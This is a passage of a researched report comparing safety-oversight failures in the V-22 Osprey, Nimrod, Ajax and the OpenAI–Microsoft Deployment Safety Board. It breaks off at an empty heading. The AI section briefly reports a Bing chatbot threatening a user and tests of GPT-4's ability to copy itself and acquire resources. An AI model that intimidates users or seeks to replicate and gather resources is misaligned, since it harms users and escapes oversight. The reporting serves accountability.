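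NAVAIR released its own review on December 12, 2025, the same day as GAO's report, and it was at least as critical. Newsday reported that the Osprey's unresolved catastrophic risks were more than 10 years old on average, compared with six years for other Navy aircraft. Twelve of them were rated 1D, more than for any other Navy aircraft. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, six of those 12 risks had already led to 74 in-flight events, three of them catastrophic.

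The review also examined 12 Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, which involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or more than $2.5 million in damage. They occurred between 2020 and 2024 and killed 20 people, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). Seven of the 12 involved failures of parts that the program had already identified as risks, and in five cases the outcome was catastrophic, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks*. The program had not dealt with these risks in time.

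The program kept the safety records, so it also had a large say in what went into them. In January 2001 the head of the test office told the panel that 177 of the 724 failures in the office's tests had safety implications. The program's safety manager reviewed them, matched about 15 to existing records and saw nothing new. The panel accepted this, which was reasonable because maintenance forms contain many trivial faults, but it meant that the program was judging the test office's evidence against its own records.

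A quarter of a century later, the program office had ruled some of the squadrons' main safety concerns out of scope. It left problems such as overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews to the services because they controlled personnel and training. According to Moldafsky, nobody carried out a risk analysis of these concerns.

### The gearbox hazard before November 2023

A gearbox with gears made of X-53, a steel alloy, drives each of the Osprey's rotors. Tiny impurities in the steel, which inspectors cannot detect, sometimes create weak points that grow into cracks. NAVAIR had counted 22 cases of cracked gears since 2006, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). NAVAIR and the manufacturers, Bell and Boeing, had known about the impurities since 2011, as The Air Current reported in August 2024 from unpublished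 safety assessments. The first in-flight gear failure they traced to an impurity happened in 2013.

The program's head of safety told Air Force investigators that assessments in 2012, 2014 and 2020 had all rated the hazard 1D, Serious. Bell's engineers, who did much of the work on these assessments, could not predict how long a damaged gearbox would keep running. In 2014 they therefore assumed that in half of all failures the gearbox would shed metal chips, the chips would set off a cockpit warning, and the aircraft would land safely.

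In 2020 they also estimated that crews of the Navy's version spent 80 percent of their time over open water with nowhere to land, which put the expected rate of catastrophic failures near eight per million flight hours. By 2022 another assessment had cut that share to 40 percent. That year Bell rated a related flaw in the steel as only Medium, a risk level that a program manager could accept alone.

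All these estimates assumed that pilots would land promptly after a chip warning, but the flight manual did not require it. A crew could ignore the first two advisories, and after the third it had only to land "as soon as practical", with the pilot choosing where. Chips often came from harmless debris or slow wear, so an experienced crew had reason to doubt that a warning was serious. The program office did not tell crews about the pattern of gear failures behind its own assessments.

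On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey was flying off southern Japan when the crew received its first advisory. A second came 23 seconds later, and a third 12 minutes after that. The pilot decided to continue toward Okinawa, 300 nautical miles away, while watching for other signs of trouble. When a more serious warning appeared, he turned toward an airfield on the island of Yakushima, although three closer islands had a usable runway or helipads. The crew then waited near the airfield for other traffic. The left gearbox failed just before landing, 49 minutes after the first advisory, and the aircraft rolled into the sea, killing all eight people aboard.

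Air Force investigators blamed both the gearbox and the pilot's decision to keep flying. They could not prove that an impurity had started the crack, though NAVAIR's later assessments attribute the crash to an impurity. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who led the Air Force's special operations command, also found that the program had given the safety assessments too little attention and had not adequately shared their findings with the services, which limited what the services could do to protect their crews.

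An investigator asked the program's head of safety whether anyone had completed the required acceptance with the Air Force, a user of the aircraft, for the Serious risks found in 2014 and 2020. The official did not know of any and added, "Those risks were not processed." In March 2024, about four months after the crash, the program office formally accepted the overall risk from impurities.

The fleet had flown for years without the signature that the rules on risk acceptance required. The Osprey apparently had no equivalent of the SUBSAFE offices. NAVAIR's engineers had reviewed the gearbox assessments, but nobody outside the program office seems to have been responsible for checking for missing acceptances. The Air Force could not use its right as a user to refuse as long as no one asked for its agreement.

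An earlier warning could have helped even without better gears. After the crash, the Air Force told crews to land as soon as practical on the first advisory and as soon as possible on the second. Under that rule, the crew off Japan would have been looking for the nearest landing place almost 49 minutes before the gearbox failed.

Better vibration monitoring might also have helped. The aircraft was recording unusual vibrations five minutes before the first advisory, but the crew could not see the data until after landing. Bell had suggested in 2014 that better monitoring might catch a crack early. The program was installing the first kits for a new monitoring system in December 2025.

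### The groundings and the restricted return

NAVAIR grounded every Osprey on December 6, 2023, a week after the crash, which shows that the command above the program office had the authority to ground the aircraft all along. NAVAIR let the Osprey fly again on March 8, 2024, with new emergency procedures and limits on its distance from a landing place, which for Air Force crews was 30 minutes. That June, Vice Admiral Carl Chebi, who then led NAVAIR, told Congress that he would not certify a return to unrestricted flight until he was satisfied with the fixes. He did not expect to do so before mid-2025.

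Chebi also described the crash as the result of a failure "that we have never seen before in the V-22 program", which was true of the particular gear that failed. Bell had considered its set of gears safe because the others could carry the load if one cracked, as had happened seven times in a neighboring set. Tests after the crash showed that the gear could fail catastrophically within five minutes of cracking.

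In November 2024 another Air Force Osprey nearly crashed in New Mexico when an impurity caused a different gear to fail just before landing. The services paused flights again in December. NAVAIR's new assessment, which The Air Current described in January 2025, counted 20 failures due to impurities in about 800,000 flight hours. One caused a fatal crash and two were near misses, including a gear that broke on a factory test stand. Those three events amount to 3.75 per million flight hours, but NAVAIR's engineers used an estimate of 7.45.

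The program planned to switch to gears made from steel melted three times instead of twice, which removes more impurities. The engineers expected this to prevent 85 percent of the failures. That would reduce their estimate from 7.45 to about 1.1 failures per million flight hours, still above the limit of one for lowering the rating from Remote to Improbable. They concluded that the risk would stay Serious "for the foreseeable future".

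This time the program sent its assessment to the operators, and Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments. Aircraft with older gearboxes returned to the earlier restrictions, while those with newer gearboxes, which were more likely to contain a hidden flaw, faced extra limits. The aircraft still didn't meet the military's usual safety standard, which allows one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours, but the people responsible for the crews now knew the risk and had signed off on the decision.

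### Accident rates and the case against the auditors

GAO measured serious accidents, which combine Class A with the next category down and include any accident that causes $600,000 or more in damage. It compared fiscal years 2023 and 2024 with the average for the eight years before:

| Service | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2022 | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2023–2024 | Increase |
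|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62 percent |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75 percent |

The Navy's version, in use since 2021, had no serious accidents through fiscal year 2024. The two recent years had only 18 accidents between the Marine Corps and the Air Force, so a few more or fewer would change the rates noticeably. Breaking Defense's *GAO finds V-22 'serious accident' rate shot up in 2023, 2024* reports that program office staff told GAO the Osprey's parts are so expensive that minor damage can push an accident into a more serious category. That may help explain why the Osprey's rates are higher than other aircraft's, but not why they rose, unless the parts also became much more expensive.

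Robbin Laird, a defense analyst who supports the Osprey, argues in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) that GAO's auditors did not clearly separate faults in the aircraft from problems of maintenance, training and crew experience, which are getting worse across military aviation. He also prefers to compare only Class A accidents, over a longer period. From 2015 to 2024, the Marine version had about 2.56 of these per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the Marine Corps average of 2.67.

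Laird's comparison usefully corrects the idea that the Marine Osprey is uniquely deadly. GAO ranked the Marine version among the ten worst of 21 aircraft types, which is close to the middle. But elsewhere in the article Laird puts the ten-year Marine rate at about 3.4, without reconciling that figure with the one in the comparison. The comparison also leaves out the Air Force version, which had the highest serious accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO analyzed.

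Laird's charge that GAO blurred the causes of accidents is weaker, because GAO did separate them. Of the 242 causes that investigators had reported for serious accidents, 138 were human error during operations and 73 were failures of the aircraft or its parts. These figures support Laird's view that crews and training deserve much attention. So does NAVAIR's review, which found more than 40 safety-critical parts in use beyond their approved life. Laird also accuses GAO of treating such problems as secondary, but GAO's first recommendation was to bring them into the same process as mechanical risks.

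In some accidents, mechanical and human causes are hard to separate. The pilot in the crash off Japan made a poor decision about a failing gearbox without information the program office had. Better training might have saved the crew, but the instructors would have needed the same information.

Laird also overstates how quickly the program solved its mechanical problems. He says regular replacement of a clutch component has effectively settled another hazard, in which the clutch slips and then grips again violently. The program first saw this in 2010 and rated it 1D. It caused the crash that killed five Marines in California in June 2022, and the program did not put effective protection in place until 2023. Regular replacement has probably reduced the danger, but NAVAIR still plans to redesign the assembly.

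Laird's best point is that the Osprey's speed and range can save lives, for instance by getting wounded troops to a hospital sooner. Commanders may reasonably accept more risk for that. They made such a choice in December 2024, but the services could not have made it before the 2023 crash.

### Progress in 2026

NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the Osprey was safe to fly "under established controls" and set out 32 recommendations. The program office expected the first full sets of purer gears in January 2026, after missing a target of summer 2025. Refitting the whole fleet should take until 2033. Redesigned clutch assemblies are due to start arriving in 2027, with completion in 2034. Until then, crews will fly with some of the old parts and depend on flight limits and prompt landings.

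NAVAIR also wants the program to brief users on open risks every year. Military Times (2025) reported that a new steering board would report annually to top officials on the aircraft's safety and readiness. These measures would make it harder for a hazard to go unnoticed. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 also produced plans, but NAVAIR found that those plans had little effect because nobody tracked the work or was accountable for it. The program office was only partly responsible for the delays, since it depended on the services for money and for aircraft to modify, and some repairs were hard to engineer.

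GAO asked the Pentagon to decide who is responsible for resolving known risks on time and for checking progress. Moldafsky told Congress in February 2026 that the changes so far focused on the Navy and Marine versions and did not cover the Air Force's efforts. The Pentagon had agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open as of July 2026.

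## Britain's Nimrod aircraft and Ajax armored vehicle

The Osprey's program office had to list the aircraft's hazards and rate each one. Since September 2002, British rules have also required a safety case for military aircraft. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod had a safety case when a fire destroyed one of the planes over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The Army's Ajax armored vehicle also had one in 2020, when soldiers testing it began to report hearing problems and possible vibration injuries.

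After the Nimrod accident, Britain created a military aviation regulator that must certify new aircraft. The regulator for land vehicles had no such power, so Ajax offers a rough test of how much difference that power makes.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 finished refueling from a tanker over Helmand Province. Within 90 seconds, the crew received fire and smoke warnings, according to Haddon-Cave (2013) in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The pilots turned toward Kandahar airfield, but the plane exploded about six minutes after the first warning. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

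Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, spent two years investigating the accident for the defense secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004 a duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have alerted the people responsible for the fleet. By then the ministry was well into preparing a safety case meant to find this kind of hazard.

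### A safety case that nobody checked

Three organizations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod in service completed the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by BAE Systems, the ministry's team and QinetiQ. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any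 of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fatal one "tolerable".

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologized for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. The apology was narrower than the review's charge that BAE managers had misled a customer.

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod had no part in preparing its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few staff at the plane's home base knew the safety case existed. The Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks, and its mechanics could have explained how often fuel escaped and where it went. Most of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that a plane that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe.

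The Nimrod's safety case was signed, unlike the Osprey's gearbox risk, which went years without a required signature. But the signatures provided very little assurance. One came from QinetiQ, a separate company with a formal duty to check, whose staff asked no intelligent questions at the meetings where they could have found the gap. QinetiQ's independence from the program did not help, because nobody made sure that it did the work.

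Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long, obscure documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. Auditors checked whether a program had followed the process rather than whether the argument was right. The format also encouraged writers to argue that a system was safe instead of looking for ways it might fail. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, coined the term "apologetic safety case" for one that explains away a known fault so that the developer can avoid a redesign.

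Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", shorten them, have the armed forces write them in-house, and give operators and mechanics a major role. Operators would very likely have improved the Nimrod's safety case. The benefit of writing it in-house is less clear, since the ministry's own team gave the fire hazard its wrong rating, and a manufacturer usually knows the design best. Kelly's advice that a safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it seems more useful here.

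### What the budget cuts did

The ministry had spent years weakening the offices that might have caught these mistakes. After a 1998 defense review, it told its logistics organization to cut costs by 20 percent in about five years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, lists what disappeared, including the post of RAF chief engineer, full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. The ministry also removed a layer of senior officers from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The Nimrod team's leader, George Baber, said he had felt "abandoned".

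Before it disappeared, the inspectorate reviewed the Nimrod fleet in 1998. Its reviewers warned that too few people were trying to sustain too much flying with aging planes. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later, Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from ordinary staff at the base.

He judged that the cuts and reorganizations were a significant cause of the accident because they left the Nimrod team distracted and poorly supervised, but he did not think they excused the people involved. That seems right, since pressure to save money helps explain why an overworked manager delegated the safety case to someone junior, but not why BAE Systems hid the gaps or why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read. Poor management of new programs also contributed. If the Nimrod's replacement had arrived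 on time, XV230 would probably have been out of service by 2006.

The Nimrod fire happened eight years after the cuts began. Someone looking for harm in the first year or two would have found little, which is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the short record since the Pentagon cut its test office in 2025.

### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He wanted thorough independence between the people operating the aircraft and those who set safety policy, wrote the rules, and audited and enforced compliance. The authority remains inside the ministry. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which works under a charter from the defense secretary and is separate from the commands that buy and fly aircraft.

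The Defence Safety Authority's most important power is certification. In the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, explained that for land equipment, only the ministry's purchasing organization checked the manufacturer's evidence that a design met the law. For aircraft and ships, the Defence Safety Authority also had to certify the result independently, so an aircraft program needs the agreement of someone who is not trying to deliver it.

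The evidence that the authority works well is thin. In 2013 Haddon-Cave, who had proposed the authority himself, said it was well on the way to becoming a world-class organization, and King called its standard high quality. Neither of them described a case in which it had stopped or restricted flying. A regulator can improve designs without grounding any aircraft, because manufacturers may fix problems to get a certificate, but a record of refusals would be better evidence of the authority's strength than praise.

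### Ajax and its early warnings

The British Army ordered 589 Ajax vehicles, in six versions, to replace reconnaissance vehicles that had been in service since the 1970s. In 2014 the ministry agreed to let the British arm of General Dynamics start manufacturing them before the company had finished demonstrating the design, so production overlapped with testing, as it had with the Sergeant York. The early commitment secured £600 million of savings and a further discount of £125 million.

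King spent about three weeks in the summer of 2021 reviewing the noise and vibration problem. The ministry then asked a barrister for a longer study of why warnings had not reached senior people. The resulting *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) is based mainly on documents from the time, along with interviews with more than 40 people. The two accounts differ on a few dates but agree on the main events.

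General Dynamics had issued internal notices about noise in 2014 and 2016, both of which said that existing controls were adequate. The later warnings came mostly from inside government:

| Date | Who raised the concern | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's purchasing organization | Long exposure to vibration could harm crews | Crews had to limit their time aboard, using the manufacturer's calculator |
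| December 2019 | The Army's armored vehicle trials unit | Trials would expose soldiers to excessive vibration | General Dynamics agreed that the vehicles needed measuring instruments, but King saw no evidence that it installed any |
| January 2020 | The ministry's science laboratory, Dstl | The calculator might underestimate noise and vibration | The purchasing organization kept using it |
| February 2020 | The trials unit's commander | The trials should not start under the current controls | The commander later accepted the controls, and trials began on March 9 |
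| July and August 2020 | Eight soldiers in the trials unit | Five had possible vibration symptoms and three had possible hearing loss | A new notice limited time in the vehicle, and trials continued |
| September 10, 2020 | The Institute of Naval Medicine | A top speed of 20 km/h instead of 30 would reduce the risk | Nobody lowered the limit |
| September 18, 2020 | Dstl | An error in the calculator had hidden much higher noise levels | Another regiment began training in the vehicles three days later |
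| September 24, 2020 | The trials unit | The next trials should wait until engineers found the cause | The Army postponed those trials, but the other regiment kept training |
| November 2020 | Army noise testers | The production model was too noisy as well | The ministry banned driving on November 9 |
| June 16, 2021 | The trials unit's commander | The ministry no longer had a safe system for operating Ajax | All driving stopped on June 25 |

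Crews entered conditions such as speed and terrain into the calculator, which gave the longest time they could safely spend in the vehicle. But it relied on a small set of data, mostly from General Dynamics, and left out some sources of noise. Noise on the vehicles reached around 117 decibels, while British law limits exposure at a worker's ear to 87. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a headset blocks some of the sound. The soldiers therefore depended on a headset that did not count as protective equipment, and the purchasing organization had questioned its performance as early as 2017.

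In December 2019 General Dynamics and the purchasing organization signed an unusual safety case. They acknowledged that they had not fully shown the vehicle was safe by design, but argued that it would be safe to operate within certain limits. This looks much like Kelly's apologetic safety case. The 2018 safety notice had called for a longer-term design change to reduce vibration, but King saw no evidence that anyone installed an engineering fix while soldiers were exposed to the vibration.

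### Who could have stopped the trials

Several people had some power to stop the Ajax trials. Each activity by the trials unit needed a letter of safety advice from the purchasing organization, which could have withheld it. According to Sheldon, the program's senior responsible owner, the Army official accountable for delivering Ajax, banned driving in November 2020 and again in June 2021. Crew members could also stop a trial if they felt symptoms of vibration injury, but that protection took effect only once someone felt ill.

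The trials unit's commander was responsible for the crews as a duty holder, an officer personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In February 2020 the commander called the use of unverified company data unethical and wrote "As the Duty Holder I do not recommend conducting the trials." This was a strong objection, but it was a recommendation rather than a refusal.

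The objection also went up the Army's ordinary chain of command instead of its separate chain of duty holders for safety risks. Both chains led to the Army's director of capability, but the ordinary one went through another officer first. Staff along that route believed it was not their job to pass on a concern that belonged in the safety chain. According to Sheldon, the director did not learn until the autumn that the trials had reportedly injured soldiers. The commander first formally passed the risk up the safety chain in June 2021, about 16 months after the original objection.

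In March 2020, safety staff in the same part of the Army took their concerns outside the chain of command to the land safety regulator. In early May, the regulator's team turned their emails and documents into a report called "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX". The regulator withdrew the report on May 7, days after issuing it. King attributes this to doubts about the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation. Officials discussed the concerns at meetings that May and June. The trials, which had stopped in March because of the pandemic, resumed on June 22.

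### Why the trials continued

Officials received contradictory information. General Dynamics insisted that its own crews had not experienced the problems, and the naval institute's first results were inconclusive. The pandemic had moved meetings online, which made informal warnings less likely. The trials unit had accepted the controls before the trials began. An official who saw only some of this could reasonably have thought the risk was under control.

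But King found that the purchasing organization did not accurately reflect the views of Dstl's experts in its advice to the Army, so work continued that should have stopped or paused. Sheldon adds that the organization discouraged Dstl from sharing a range of technical concerns directly with the Army's safety staff.

Reports of harm from Ajax were also scattered across three separate records. By November 2020 the Army's central reporting office had received reports of only 12 incidents. General Dynamics' system held 23 reports from the Army's trials between December 2018 and May 2021. The trials unit's own spreadsheet listed 75 events with symptoms or potential injury in the year to June 2021. The joint safety panel's minutes from before the trials mention twisted ankles and trapped fingers, but no possible injuries from noise or vibration.

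King concluded that the warnings together justified a halt, although each alone might not have. Officials kept asking for more data before they would stop the trials, but relied on unverified data to continue them. SUBSAFE reverses that burden of proof by keeping a submarine in port unless there is evidence that it is safe. Better evidence was also fairly quick to get. The naval institute took measurements between August 10 and 30, 2020, and had preliminary findings by September 10. If the purchasing organization had asked for similar tests when Dstl first raised its doubts in January, it could have had preliminary findings around the time the trials began.

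### The soldiers and the schedule

By December 9, 2021, the ministry had identified 310 people who had experienced noise and vibration from Ajax vehicles:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Returned to duty with no health impact | 238 |
| Still under specialist outpatient care | 17 |
| Recommended for long-term limits on noise exposure | 11 |
| Discharged, some for reasons related to hearing loss | 4 |
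| Declined assessment or had not been able to attend | 40 |

These figures do not show how many people Ajax injured. Seven of the 11 people facing long-term limits had hearing problems before they worked on the vehicle, and King could not yet establish that Ajax had caused anyone's current hearing loss. But 40 people had no result, so the number affected could be higher than the table shows.

King wrote that the ministry did not treat safety as "an equal partner to cost, schedule and military capability". The paper that supported the 2014 decision had sections on cost, schedule and commercial matters but no details on safety. He also thought the Army tacitly expected soldiers to put up with noise and vibration.

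Sheldon put more weight on schedule pressure. The Army was supposed to have its first usable vehicles in July 2020, and managers treated that date as "immovable". By September 2019 the Army's program director saw only a 10 percent chance of meeting it, even under a reduced definition of readiness, but reports to headquarters still described it as achievable. The Army missed the date, and Sheldon found that the pressure to meet it had led to compromises on safety and influenced decisions to continue the trials.

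Neither review blamed individuals, but King said that General Dynamics had built a vehicle the ministry considered unfit for purpose. The company was in a contract dispute with the ministry and declined to let Sheldon interview its vice president, although it commented on parts of a draft. The published account of why the trials continued therefore comes mainly from the government's side.

### Declared ready, then withdrawn

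The ministry made changes after the reviews. *Ajax Vehicles* (Chalk, 2022) reports that by November 2022 the trials used live monitoring of each crew's exposure to noise and vibration. In January 2023 the ministry's top civil servant told Parliament that it had found a "workable solution" to both. BBC News' *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* reports that the government accepted 15 of Sheldon's recommendations and another nine in principle, and that a minister said the project had "turned the corner". The Ministry of Defence's *Update of SMP02* (2024) changed the guidance for project safety committees so that they would consider and record dissenting opinions.

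In late 2025 the ministry declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, meaning a squadron could take it on operations. Senior officials had told Luke Pollard, the defense minister responsible, that the vehicle was "demonstrably safe", according to UK Defence Journal. That November, 35 soldiers reported symptoms consistent with noise and vibration injuries during an exercise called Titan Storm. Pollard ordered that training with the vehicle be paused indefinitely.

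A review of the advice given to ministers found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level". *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reports that on January 22, 2026, Pollard announced that the senior responsible owner was no longer in post, withdrew the declaration and said that trials would resume. Sheldon had described the same failure to inform ministers less than three years earlier. His recommendations had included better briefing of senior people and more candid reports to ministers, but a minister had again made a decision without knowing the full safety concerns.

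Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's safety investigators had attributed the soldiers' symptoms to a combination of factors rather than a single cause. A separate panel of 51 experts agreed with the investigators that Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it within the correct limits. The panel still made 41 recommendations, including some on maintenance, training, motion sickness and vibration.

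The Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), a July 14 statement, reported that trials had restarted and that Army training would begin shortly. The ministry had resumed accepting vehicles and had taken 16. Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, was due to finish another review of the events that led to the 2025 declaration by the autumn. In February the ministry still expected the full fleet to be ready by the end of 2029, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax to reach full capability by 2029 if not scrapped*.

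### Would an aviation-style regulator have helped?

The land regulator required each program to have a safety case and specified the structure, but took no part in approving it. Nobody independently certified vehicles built specially for the military. King noted that civilian regulators cover most of what the Army does on land, which may explain why the ministry's own regulator had stayed small. He found its checks well below the level for aircraft and ships, and recommended giving it the resources to provide assurance or certification modeled on the aviation authority's.

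A certifying regulator would probably have made a difference in 2020. It would have received a safety case whose authors admitted they had not fully shown the design to be safe, and it could have withheld approval until someone measured the noise and vibration. The land regulator had to persuade other people to act, and when they challenged its evidence, it had no other way to make them. If the vehicle had needed its approval, the program, not the regulator, would have had to strengthen the evidence.

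However, regulators normally certify finished designs, and the soldiers in the trials unit were helping to test an unfinished one. A certificate required only before Ajax entered service would have come too late for them. The regulator would also have needed to approve the trials, as the US Air Force's munitions board does for tests on its aircraft. It would have needed a clearer standard, because the ministry had none of its own for noise and vibration in new land equipment and relied on general workplace law. It would also have needed experts willing to question the calculator, because accepting General Dynamics' figures would have repeated QinetiQ's mistake.

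The case for an independent regulator is weaker for 2025. Crews had better monitoring by then, and the expert panel later judged the vehicle safe within its limits, so a regulator might well have certified it. Certifying the design would not have ensured that every vehicle on the exercise was properly maintained. But Pollard relied on ministry officials to tell him whether Ajax was safe. If an independent regulator had been required to give its own written opinion before the declaration, he could have compared it with what the officials told him and asked about any differences.

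## OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and a major investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable AI models before release. Microsoft tested one model on the public without the board's clearance. Separately, OpenAI's former chief technology officer said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had falsely told her that lawyers considered another model exempt from the board's review.

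Some of the evidence comes from sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission.

### What the board had to approve

Both companies described the board in October 2023, in papers for a British summit on AI safety. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in a partner's product. Staff prepared a file for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Microsoft then did its own review of the product built on the model.

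According to OpenAI (2023), the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy" models above the threshold. Taken literally, this means neither company could deploy such a model without the board's approval. Microsoft mentioned only a review, which could be a weaker power than approval, as it is for the Navy's explosives board.

In describing the board, neither company named its members, gave the threshold or explained how members voted. Neither said what would happen if the two sides disagreed, or whether a chief executive could overrule the board. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how independent the board was of the people who wanted to launch a model.

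The board considered whether to deploy a model, but not whether to train it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, which it released to the public in March 2023, was the first deployment eligible for review. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 with an older model, was therefore outside the board's scope.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through its search engine, Bing, without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in The New Yorker in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews, and Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes their account.

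The release took a long time to become public. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this, and Madhyamam reported that the company later admitted the release. Neither company had mentioned the Indian test when describing the board in 2023, although OpenAI wrote that the review of GPT-4 had taught it "valuable lessons".

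Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the model posed little risk but that the precedent mattered. If a company skips a review because it thinks a model is harmless, its staff may later skip the review of a harmful one.

OpenAI's own tests support Campbell's view of the model. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of research into dangerous weapons, but that access to the model alone was not enough to produce one. The model was poor at building cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested early versions, found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help.

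Those tests came before GPT-4's public release, but not necessarily before the trial in India. OpenAI also used the results to train the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, so people in India may have used a version without that training. Microsoft may have guessed correctly that the risk was low, but it did not have the board's judgment to rely on.

There is a reasonable case for small public trials. In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot unsettled a New York Times journalist with strange and hostile replies. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). But an earlier version had sent similar messages to a user in India named Gupta months before. It replied "No one will listen to you or believe you" when Gupta threatened to report it.

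It is unclear whether Gupta's version used GPT-4. Either way, a public trial improves safety only if someone collects the bad results and acts on them before the wider launch. A review board could have made that a condition of approving the trial.

Microsoft's staff may have regarded the Indian test as an experiment rather than a release. But by the description Microsoft gave a year later, testing the model on Bing users looks like a first release, a downstream deployment or both. Military rules are clearer because MIL-STD-882E and the Air Force's munitions board cover testing and fielding.

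### The disputed exemption

The second dispute arose inside OpenAI. Mira Murati was its chief technology officer at the time. In a video deposition shown in court on May 6, 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

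Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and testified that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). This is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong. Whether it was a lie depends on what Kwon had told Altman, who could have misunderstood or exaggerated a looser remark.

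The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also named that model in court and contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. But according to AI Directory's summary of the testimony, Murati had the model reviewed anyway.

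Murati's sworn account is better evidence than Molo's contention, since the judge had told jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts. If Murati is right, the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, but only because an executive doubted what the chief executive had told her. Someone more junior or more trusting might have allowed its release without a review.

David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, answered a question that assumed Molo's version was true. He said a nonprofit's directors could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer therefore supports Campbell's point about precedent, but it is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

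Altman's reported replies were general. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also said under cross-examination that he did not think he had misled people he did business with, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the lawsuit's allegations and argued that Musk wanted to undercut a competitor. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined in August 2024, after both episodes.

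### Who decides whether a review applies

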